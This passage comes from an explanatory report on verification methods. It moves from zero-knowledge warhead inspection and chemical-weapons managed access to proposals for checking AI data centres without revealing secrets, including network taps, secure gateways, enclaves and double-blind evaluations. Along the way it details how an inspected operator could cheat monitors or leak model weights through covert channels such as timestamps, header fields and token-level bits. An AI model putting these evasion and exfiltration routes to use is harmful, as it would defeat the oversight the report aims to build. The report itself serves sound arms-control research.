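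The designers made the device light, battery-powered and modular, using standard commercial components. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests of the device in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotope ratios. The two countries then changed the analysis to improve its accuracy and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. By 2015 it could confirm, in a laboratory, that weapons-grade plutonium was present.

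The partners did not regard this as enough for a real inspection. In the laboratory they knew what each sample contained, so they could count the wrong results. An inspector facing an unknown object in a closed container would see only the light, and the partners were still working out how much to trust it. Even a correct green light would show only that the container held plutonium of the right grade, and a state could put such plutonium in a container without a warhead.

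Joint design eased the double trust problem because each side knew what the device was supposed to do. It also restricted the work, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any. The partners therefore never discussed or used information that could aid proliferation. Two nuclear powers would not face that restriction in the same form, but they would have more reason to suspect each other of tampering.

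### Cancelling the secret before anyone measures it

An information barrier collects secret data that it must then protect. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and the computer scientist Boaz Barak sought to avoid collecting the data at all, using an idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their 2012 design, the host starts two detectors at the same secret random number and exposes one to the reference warhead and the other to the test object. Each final reading looks random, but the difference between them shows whether the objects match.

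They replaced this hypothetical detector with a real one in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013) and published the protocol in *Nature* in 2014. A bubble detector contains superheated droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. It has no electronics for anyone to tamper with. If an array of these detectors stands behind a warhead in a beam of neutrons, the pattern of bubbles forms an X-ray-like image of the warhead's interior. The protocol hides that image by putting its negative into the detectors beforehand:

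1. The parties choose a reference warhead, ideally from a deployed missile, and place it and the test object in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a number, *N*max, which is the count a detector would show if nothing stood in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the orientations and detector positions to be measured.
4. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, it preloads pairs of detectors with enough bubbles to bring the total up to *N*max.
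5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes behind the reference and which goes behind the test object.
6. After the exposure, the inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows *N*max, apart from random noise.

With an *N*max of 1,000, three positions might give the following totals, which are invented for illustration. The fake lets too many neutrons through. The inspector sees only the total for the object actually present.

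| Position | Preload (secret) | Added by a real warhead | Total for a real warhead | Added by the fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edge** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| **Shell** | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 610 | 1,060 |
| **Core** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 420 | 1,120 |

The noise must also be uninformative. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose typical deviation is the square root of the average, so a count averaging 1,000 varies by about 32. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles at the core, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17. An inspector who saw many such counts could infer the 300 from the smaller scatter. The preload must therefore follow a Poisson distribution too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total then varies like any other Poisson count with an average of 1,000. The inspector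 could have generated the same numbers without the inspection, and so learns nothing from them.

The inspector's choice in step 5 prevents the host from reliably tailoring a preload to a fake. A host with one fake could prepare one detector for the reference and another for the fake, but the inspector has only a 50% chance of assigning them as the host planned. If the inspector swaps them, both totals come out wrong. Over five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

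### How well the protocol works

The 2013 paper tested the idea in a computer simulation with 367 detectors. The test item was a non-nuclear object that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems, and the fake had lead in place of 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. The researchers set the alarm so that 5% of genuine items would fail and need a retest. With the best statistical test, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to reduce the chance of passing the fake to below 1%, while less efficient tests needed up to 150. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) reports that for the 2014 version the researchers raised *N*max to 5,000 and simulated a subtler fake, with 543 grams of tungsten (7% of the total) missing from one segment of the outer ring.

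In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version. They used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood in place of warheads, and put seven bubble detectors behind them. They repeated each measurement ten times and added the counts, which gave an *N*max of 1,191. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the totals scattered around that number as the theory predicted. The detectors clearly exposed three of the four fakes, in which the team had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one.

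In the fourth fake, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. Chance alone would produce a deviation this large 1.3% of the time, so the parties would reject the fake if their threshold were 5% but accept it if it were 1%. More bubbles or repeated tests would make the result clearer. The experiment supports the principle, but it used one orientation and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

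Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's odds of cheating successfully when it presents many fakes at once. Suppose it offers one reference and nine fakes, with one preload for the reference and nine for the fakes. The inspector assigns the ten preloads at random, so the reference has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the right one. If a mismatch still escapes notice 10% of the time, the host's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. They thought this might be low enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would reduce the host's chance.

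### Objections to the protocol

A panel at Sandia examined the scheme in September 2014, and Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) recorded the panel's objections in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. The protocol proves that objects are alike, but they could all be empty containers, so the inspector must have other grounds for accepting at least one as a warhead. The panel saw no way to avoid this requirement. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, propose taking the reference warhead at random from a missile base during an unannounced visit. A suspicious rival might still think that the host had planted fakes there. The Sandia panel suggested choosing several deployed warheads and showing that they match, which would make that deception more expensive.

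The panel's other main objection was that mistakes or equipment faults could reveal the secret, which stays hidden only if the preload and the object cancel exactly. If the host places the object slightly out of line, the edges of its components appear in the totals. If the neutron beam fails to switch on, the inspector reads the preload itself, which is a complete negative of the warhead. Small errors may be invisible in one inspection but add up over many. Even routine equipment checks are a problem, because an inspector will want to see the equipment reject a fake, and a rejection reveals part of the preload.

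As a simple partial remedy, both the Princeton group and the Sandia panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector learns how many detectors had wrong totals but not where they had been placed. The panel was unsure whether the size of the deviations could still reveal information.

Glaser and Goldston proposed a physical version of a commitment for the remaining cases. The parties photograph the detectors without looking at them and leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if they contain no secret, and the inspector compares them with the photographs to check that the host changed nothing. But a cheating host would withhold the results that exposed it, so the parties would have to decide beforehand how many withheld results count as a failure.

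Repetition also takes far longer than in cryptography, where a computer can repeat a challenge thousands of times in seconds. A single neutron measurement may take from tens of minutes to several hours, and the panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen per object.

### Later designs

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) raised a different objection. Fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way, so the original protocol could miss a fake made of well-chosen materials. The Princeton group had already proposed adding a second, lower-energy beam. The MIT group instead used high-energy photons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. The beam passes through the object and then strikes a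 foil the host made from some of the same isotopes. The signal depends on both the object and the foil, so an inspector who doesn't know the foil's thickness cannot work out what the object contributed.

Vavrek and colleagues used depleted uranium to represent the warhead material and lead to represent the fake. They matched the two layers' mass per unit area to within 1% and could still tell them apart with high confidence in a realistic measurement time. But the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees whole spectra rather than a flat result, and they acknowledge some uncertainty about how much information it protects.

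Kowitt and colleagues, some of them from the same MIT group, combined a secret foil with an information barrier simple enough to inspect. Their device runs no software and has about 500 analogue parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for either side to X-ray or cut open. A neutron's energy determines how long it takes to reach the detector, and the device counts only neutrons that arrive within an agreed time window. In a test, they used one window for energies at which uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly and another for energies at which it does not. The inspector receives the two counts and divides one by the other. The raw signal, which could contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the parts.

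The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference is about six times its uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed.

The test used flat plates, and the team has not yet tested the device on a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unstable, and the result comes from the two days when it was stable. The parties would still need to check the detector, the power supply and the cables, which are not among the 500 parts. Even so, they could examine the whole circuit, which they cannot do with a modern chip. The tradeoff is less flexibility, because changing the measurement means physically adjusting the circuit.

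### Managed access to whole sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies the same idea to buildings. When a member demands a short-notice "challenge inspection", the host must let inspectors in but may negotiate what they see. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the rules for this managed access.

The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. Nobody on the team may be a citizen of the accusing or accused state, although the accuser may send an observer. The host can dispute the boundary of the site but must grant access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. Once the team reaches the boundary, it monitors the exits and may inspect departing vehicles. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.

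At a briefing, the host may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. It chooses the entry and exit points, then negotiates with the inspectors over which places they will visit, what they will do there and which samples they will take. It may remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a room. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. This limit works like an information barrier, because the inspectors learn whether the plant has handled a banned substance but not what else it makes.

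Under random selective access, the host limits how many buildings or rooms the inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may enter ten. If a banned activity occupies one room, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If it occupies four, the chance that all ten choices miss is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%, so they have a 70% chance of finding at least one. The other 30 rooms remain private. The method is better at detecting large violations than small ones, and it works only if the host cannot move the evidence after learning which rooms the inspectors chose.

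A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the alleged violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may take measures to protect national security but may not use that right to conceal a violation. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received, so a host's refusal of every alternative will be on record. The annex also bars the team from keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant.

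No challenge inspection has ever been carried out, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute over what counts as reasonable. Exercises provide some evidence. In one, held in December 2010, Norwegians playing inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania visited a weapons laboratory in fictional Torland, where staff of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment played the hosts. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

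During the visit, the hosts would not share building plans, and their vague descriptions caused misunderstandings about what the storage building was for. The inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove nuclear material. The hosts also refused to discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the radiation detector would work on them. They knew too little about the room to rule out a faked measurement, and they left without a plan for future inspections. Fire and explosives rules, unrelated to secrecy, also restricted the time available and the inspectors' contact with one another.

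Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should define technical terms before any visit, allow for several visits while they develop procedures, and write those procedures down so that access does not depend on the host's goodwill. The parties should also ask why a piece of information is classified, because a host can change a building's security system after disclosing part of it but cannot take back a warhead design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted in a separate exercise between the US and Britain in 2010 and 2011.

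### What carries over to computing

Letting the inspector choose after the host has committed transfers well to computing. In the warhead protocol, the host must prepare every detector before knowing where the inspector will use each one. A laboratory could likewise commit to all its logs before the verifier chooses which entries to test. To cheat, it would have to falsify all the logs consistently or risk exposure. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) already applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to records of where a state keeps its warheads. Digital challenges are also easy to repeat, which removes one of the Sandia panel's objections.

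The duty to offer other proof also applies to data centers. An operator that refuses to show a hall's workload records could instead offer power readings or demonstrate that the hall's chips lack the fast links a large run needs. The Torland exercise suggests that the parties should agree in advance on a list of acceptable substitutes.

Templates are less useful for checking training runs. Warheads of one model are supposed to be identical, so a match with a genuine one is informative, but training runs differ by design, so resemblance to a known, permitted run would prove little. A compute threshold is closer to an attribute test and has the same weakness, because the operator knows exactly how large a run can be without failing the test.

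The warhead methods also depend on a signal that the host can't easily forge, whereas an operator could easily forge its logs. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. A rule on computation avoids part of this difficulty, but inspectors still need workload records to check compliance.

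The double trust problem is also harder in AI verification. Kowitt and colleagues could avoid it by not using digital chips, since counting neutrons in two windows needs only a few hundred parts. A verifier of AI training has to process logs from thousands of processors, which no circuit of that size could do. The processors under inspection are also chips that neither side can fully examine. The equipment also changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the CWC's procedures from 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the parties would have to certify and authenticate new equipment repeatedly.

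Managed access is somewhat less effective in data centres for a similar reason. A chemical plant would struggle to remove a production line in 108 hours while inspectors watched the gates, but a data centre operator can erase a disk in much less time or send its contents out by cable. The CWC also lets the host shroud its computers and log them off, because chemical inspectors usually don't need to see them. In a data centre, the computers are what inspectors need to examine, so covering them would hide the evidence as well as the secrets.

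## Checking AI data centres without handing over their data

One way round this is to let machines inside the building read the sensitive records and release only a short result. The operator declares what its chips have done, and the machines rerun a random sample of that work to check that the output matches. Baker and colleagues set two tests for such a declaration. It must be faithful, meaning that the declared work produces the claimed results, and unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work. For a training run, the machines might check that successive saved copies of the model improve at the rate researchers would expect. Simpler instruments can't replace this step. Kimpson and colleagues point out, for example, that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

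The machines need the inputs, the code and the model to rerun the work, and these are what the operator most wants to hide. Proposals for protecting them differ mainly in whose hardware each side has to trust. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, and Harack and colleagues describe digital perimeters, which commit to the traffic of a whole cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. Opening the case would wipe the secret keys inside. Other proposals use the secure enclaves that chip makers already sell.

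### Recording one request

The most detailed plan for rival states is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It assumes the worst case, in which the inspected party is a government working with all its companies to break the agreement unnoticed, and the verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal model weights, code and training data. Neither wants to be caught, which makes the defence easier because a secret attacker has to get past every layer of protection at every attempt.

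Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question enters a monitored group of servers over a cable, and the answer comes back over the same cable. A network tap copies everything that passes, including other customers' traffic and file transfers, and cannot distinguish which bytes belong to the question. Networks carry data in small units called packets. The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

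The tap could leak secrets, because it handles the inspected party's data on the verifier's behalf. Cankaya would build it from fixed circuits that run no software and give the inspected party a copy of everything the tap sends. The inspected party computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so anything extra would show up as a mismatch. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

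The inspected party could try to falsify the record by sending traffic around the tap, so guards or cameras monitor the cabling and the people who enter. Sensors also detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, but send the verifier only an alarm.

The inspected party keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job. The inspected party may lie in the manifest, but later steps test it. It can also give the verifier a simplified manifest with labels such as "file download" to help the verifier choose more useful samples, though these labels reveal the site's mix of work. Even without labels, if each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the verifier can estimate how busy the cable is by counting the hashes.

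### Running the sample again

At any time while the records are kept, the verifier can choose some hashes at random and challenge the inspected party to produce the data they were computed from. The challenge arrives over a one-way link, which the inspected party monitors for signals travelling in the other direction.

The inspected party then loads the data into an evaluation environment, a small group of sealed-off computers that might fill three racks in the same data centre. It cannot substitute more innocent data, because the hashes would not match. If the data are missing or do not match, the party fails the challenge outright.

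The environment contains at least three computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. The inspected party trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each computer receives the same data, reassembles the packets into the question and the answer, compares them with the manifest, and reruns the declared model on the question. A different answer may mean that the inspected party lied about the work or that something malfunctioned, so it leads to an investigation.

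This test works best if the rerun is exact, which is difficult because chips round numbers off. If a chip adds the same numbers in a different order, the last digits may change, which may change a word of the answer. The inspected party therefore has to record the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment while a model answers users. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but has not yet made the program efficient.

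The rerun also needs fast AI chips, which no party can fully inspect. Each party therefore uses a small, simple computer to control a fast, untrusted one. The small computer sends the fast one the question but not the answer that the inspected party claimed, and then compares the two answers itself. This prevents a tampered fast computer from faking a match by copying the claimed answer.

After the rerun, each computer checks whether the work complied with the agreement. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether the model is on an approved list or the job was training. Others need judgement, such as whether a conversation served a banned purpose. Cankaya would leave these to AI inspectors, possibly limited to a fixed set of answers, as in a protocol called Agentic Witnessing. Such inspectors can make mistakes, and a cheat may try to manipulate them.

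Finally, the computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they found no violation, the result may be just a list of the hashes they checked. If they found one, it may also identify the hashes that point to the suspicious data. A computer that always answered "compliant" or falsely reported violations would disagree with the others and trigger an investigation. Disagreement can also leak information, because a computer could send the verifier one bit by deliberately blocking a result. The parties therefore agree beforehand on how many such faults they will tolerate.

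The evaluation environment is the riskiest part of the system for the inspected party. The verifier's computer there works directly on model weights and customer data, so Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Guards can protect three racks more strictly than a whole data centre, but the paper leaves open who would safely install the computers and supply their power, and how many environments to build. Building one in every data centre would keep secret data on site but create more places to guard, while sharing one would require transporting secret data.

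### How much the verifier has to check

Most records never need to enter the evaluation environment. If 1% of the records are false and a check always detects a false one, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. The method suits violations that take up a noticeable share of the work, as a large training run would, but 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a single forbidden conversation among a million permitted ones.

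Training is harder to record than conversations because the chips exchange far more data with one another. The parties could draw the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster or tap the very fast links inside it. Internal taps would probably have to start with random samples of the traffic. Taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, according to Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Cankaya's target for the complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

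The recorded traffic could support many different claims. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists several, including that no unreported training took place and that evaluators tested the real model rather than a decoy. Cankaya regards this flexibility as an advantage, because totals of computation are weak evidence of compliance with rules on how people use a model. For Daley's reference case, which limits only the size of undeclared training runs, the flexibility also creates a risk, because the evaluation computers can run any program and the same records could be used to answer questions that the parties never agreed to ask. The parties can reduce this risk if the small control computers accept only programs that both sides have signed. Their disclosure specification then has to cover each program as well as the form of its answer.

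### Why the two sides do not share a chip

A single computer that both sides trusted would make most of this duplication unnecessary. Cankaya advises researchers to give that goal low priority because, as in warhead inspections, neither side could rule out a hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya judges that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

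Verifying a chip's design and manufacture does not solve the problem either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of verification methods, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Software updates cannot repair a flaw built into the hardware once the chip is in use.

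The two sides can instead share parts that do no computing, such as a passive optical splitter, in which glass fibres are joined so that light entering through one leaves through two. Inspectors can examine the glass under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends hashes down a fibre, the splitter gives the inspected party the same light signal that goes to the verifier.

Even when the hashes match, the light carrying them could contain a second message, for example in its timing or wavelength. To remove it, the inspected party converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light on its own schedule. The inspected party could alter the hashes during this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's tap, which compares it with the signal it sent. Each side uses its own electronics to check the other's, and the only parts both must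 accept are simple optical ones and the physical enclosure.

This arrangement still depends on physical security. The splitter offers no protection if light can leave by another route, and both sides must be able to check that nobody has replaced the glass. Cankaya suggests making the parts easy to swap, so that either side can pick one without warning and send it to a laboratory.

### Joint random numbers and the Secure Gateway Device

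Cankaya and colleagues use the same parts in a Secure Gateway Device, which would sit between a data centre's chips and the outside world. The device mainly protects the verifier. An operator that had run a forbidden job might hide the results in ordinary traffic, and a hash would record them but not stop them from leaving.

The device first cleans the packet headers, which contain the delivery details. Some header fields, such as the numbers that identify a connection, can take almost any value, so whoever chooses them could use them to send a message. The device can't set them by a public formula, because an outsider could then predict them and might hijack the connection.

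The two sides solve this by choosing the numbers together. Each side's equipment picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ. If one side picks 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side knows the other's number when it commits, so neither can steer the result, and the result is random if at least one side chose at random. The equipment prepares these numbers in advance to avoid delaying the traffic, and both sides use splitters to check that the device inserts the right ones.

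The device then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry less information. It also hashes their contents. If the operator encrypts traffic inside the data centre, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator keeps the keys so that the evaluation environment can read it later. The operator must store all the data that was hashed for as long as the agreement requires.

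The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's answers. If the evaluation computers tolerate small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could escape the check. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Exact reruns could bring the figure close to zero, which makes the records of software versions and request numbers important.

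### Putting a limit on unexplained output

In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026) base the check on this remaining gap. Their design isolates the inspected party's servers and routes all traffic through a device called a verifier interlock, which records encrypted commitments to that traffic. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the inspected party must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less room the output has to carry the results of an undeclared job.

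Information theory can measure that room. If a computation gave the actual token a probability *p*, the token contains −log₂ *p* bits that the computation did not explain. A model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens can fit some 17 bits into each token if the verifier cannot predict it at all. If the permitted computation gives each actual token a probability of 99%, only about 0.0145 bits per token remain unexplained, so a 1,000-token answer has room for about 15 hidden bits instead of 17,000.

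With a limit of this kind, the verifier can accept a rerun that is slightly inexact. The limit restricts only what leaves the servers, so a forbidden computation could still run inside them. But a newly trained model is a huge file, and removing it under a tight limit would be very slow. The operator would also struggle to use the new model from outside, because the permitted model would often fail to predict the new model's answers.

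The verifier still has to get the computation rerun without seeing the inputs, and Petrie and Mühlhäuser offer three ways to do this:

- The inspected party reruns the work on its own computer inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The secrets stay on the owner's hardware, and the enclosure can cut that hardware off from outside help. The inspected party has to be sure that the enclosure is not recording anything.
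- The verifier reruns the work on its own computer inside an enclosure that the inspected party controls. The verifier can trust the calculation, while the inspected party relies on the enclosure to keep the computer from sending out what it has read.
- The inspected party supplies a zero-knowledge proof, so no equipment belonging to the verifier has to handle the data.

Cankaya's evaluation environment is closest to the second option, with extra computers to check the verifier's computers. Petrie and Mühlhäuser describe their protocol and possible attacks on it, and sketch a plan for a prototype.

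### Checks that rely on secure enclaves

Companies and auditors that are not military rivals can often accept a chip from a large manufacturer, so they can use the enclaves already on the market. The enclaves' protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that if those numbers stay secret and the enclave's software is sound, a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the protection.

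*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The model's owner sends encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test without revealing the questions to the owner or the weights to the auditor. It then releases one overall score, with an attestation that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check a public log to confirm that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

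The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and handling toxic requests. The test involved no real secrets, so it examined whether the system worked and what it cost. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores without it, and $0.12 on the GPU. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave more than doubled it again.

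Compressing the model to fit in the enclave also reduced its accuracy. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one.

Both parties have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave. They could instead run the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves, and each rely on the result from the one it trusts. A false score would then be less likely to be accepted, but confidentiality would be weaker, because every enclave receives the secrets and a single faulty one can leak them. Cankaya's design carries the same risk because it gives the data to three computers. It tries to limit that risk by sealing the computers in and comparing everything they send out.

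In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried the enclave method with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. The method was therefore used to protect the verifier's secrets as well as the inspected party's. Hiding the questions was meant to stop them from leaking into later training, which would make future scores meaningless.

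Two evaluations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in that country. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that an earlier trial, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, used only public material. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software for that trial and for the Gemini evaluations.

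The software lets each side approve the other's code before anything runs. Either side can hide secret parts of its code, and the enclave checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The side that sets up the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini needed some of Google's private code, which the engineers judged would take too much work to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions, but it knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system to check it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators had to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which made the protected chips, and Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and helped certify that the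 setup was secure.

That may be acceptable between a company and an auditor it has chosen, but rival governments would be unlikely to accept it. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone the manufacturers' own governments. China, for example, would have to believe that American chip makers had not given their keys to the US government.

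An enclave also proves only what happened inside it. The pilot could show that a particular model received a particular score, but not what Google's other chips were doing. To check that no undeclared training run took place, a verifier would still need to account for every other chip on the site. An enclave could run the compliance test within such a system but could not replace the taps and guards.

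### What exists so far

Engineers have built some of these components, mostly separately. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two companies, Ulyssean and Amodo, prototyped network taps in 2025 and 2026.

| System | What exists | What remains to be built or tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Network taps** | Physical prototypes | Taps that can withstand a hostile state, and taps for the fastest internal links |
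| **Secure Gateway Device** | A software simulation at about 39 megabits a second | A hardware version; one typical data centre link is about 2,500 times faster |
| **Cankaya's evaluation environment** | Software that reproduces the rounding of one small model | The sealed room, the three sets of computers and the comparison of their results |
| **Petrie and Mühlhäuser's design** | A protocol and a sketched plan for a prototype | The prototype |
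| **Attestable Audits** | A working prototype with an open model and public tests | A version that uses protected GPUs |
| **Double-blind evaluation** | Two live runs with secret weights and secret questions | Models too large for one GPU, and full inspection of the code |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. They base this on existing equipment. Stock exchanges already tap their networks, and other researchers have cleaned packet headers on links of 100 gigabits a second. Combining the parts and having skilled attackers test them would take longer, so Harack and colleagues' 2025 estimate of about five years of serious work still looks reasonable for a complete system.

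Enclaves are further along, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting organised by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, concluded that current versions are generally unsuitable for models whose weights take up several terabytes. They also give limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. The summary argues that if a hostile state controls the building, reports from trusted hardware inside it are probably not enough, and verifiers should add physical measurements from outside the chips. According to the summary, current methods could prove which model is running, but proving how much computation went into training needs more research. Daley's reference case depends on proving the amount of training computation.

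Legal agreements and code review may take more time than the computation. NVIDIA's figures suggest that protected GPUs lose less than 5% of their speed, while Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review caused the main delays in double-blind evaluation. Google and its evaluators left some code unchecked even though they wanted the pilot to succeed. Two governments would have to review the software for at least three sets of computers, and again after every update, while each suspected the other of hiding something in it.

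## Zero-knowledge proofs and what they leave visible

With zero-knowledge proofs, the two governments would have less software to review. The inspected party runs the compliance check on its own machines and sends the verifier only a short file showing that the result is correct.

Cryptographers call the inspected party the prover. The statement to be proved is public, for example "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations". The prover also holds a secret that makes the statement true, such as the full training record, which cryptographers call the witness. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

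- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

To make "learns nothing" precise, cryptographers imagine a simulator, a program that knows the public statement but not the witness. It tries to write a fake record of everything the verifier would see. The proof is zero-knowledge if, for every verifier, even one that breaks the rules, some efficient simulator can write a record that no efficient test can tell from a real one. In symbols, for every such test *D*,

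|Pr[*D*(real) = 1] − Pr[*D*(simulated) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. The verifier could have run the simulator alone, so the real exchange gave it nothing more. The warhead protocol applies the same reasoning to bubble counts.

### A proof with small numbers

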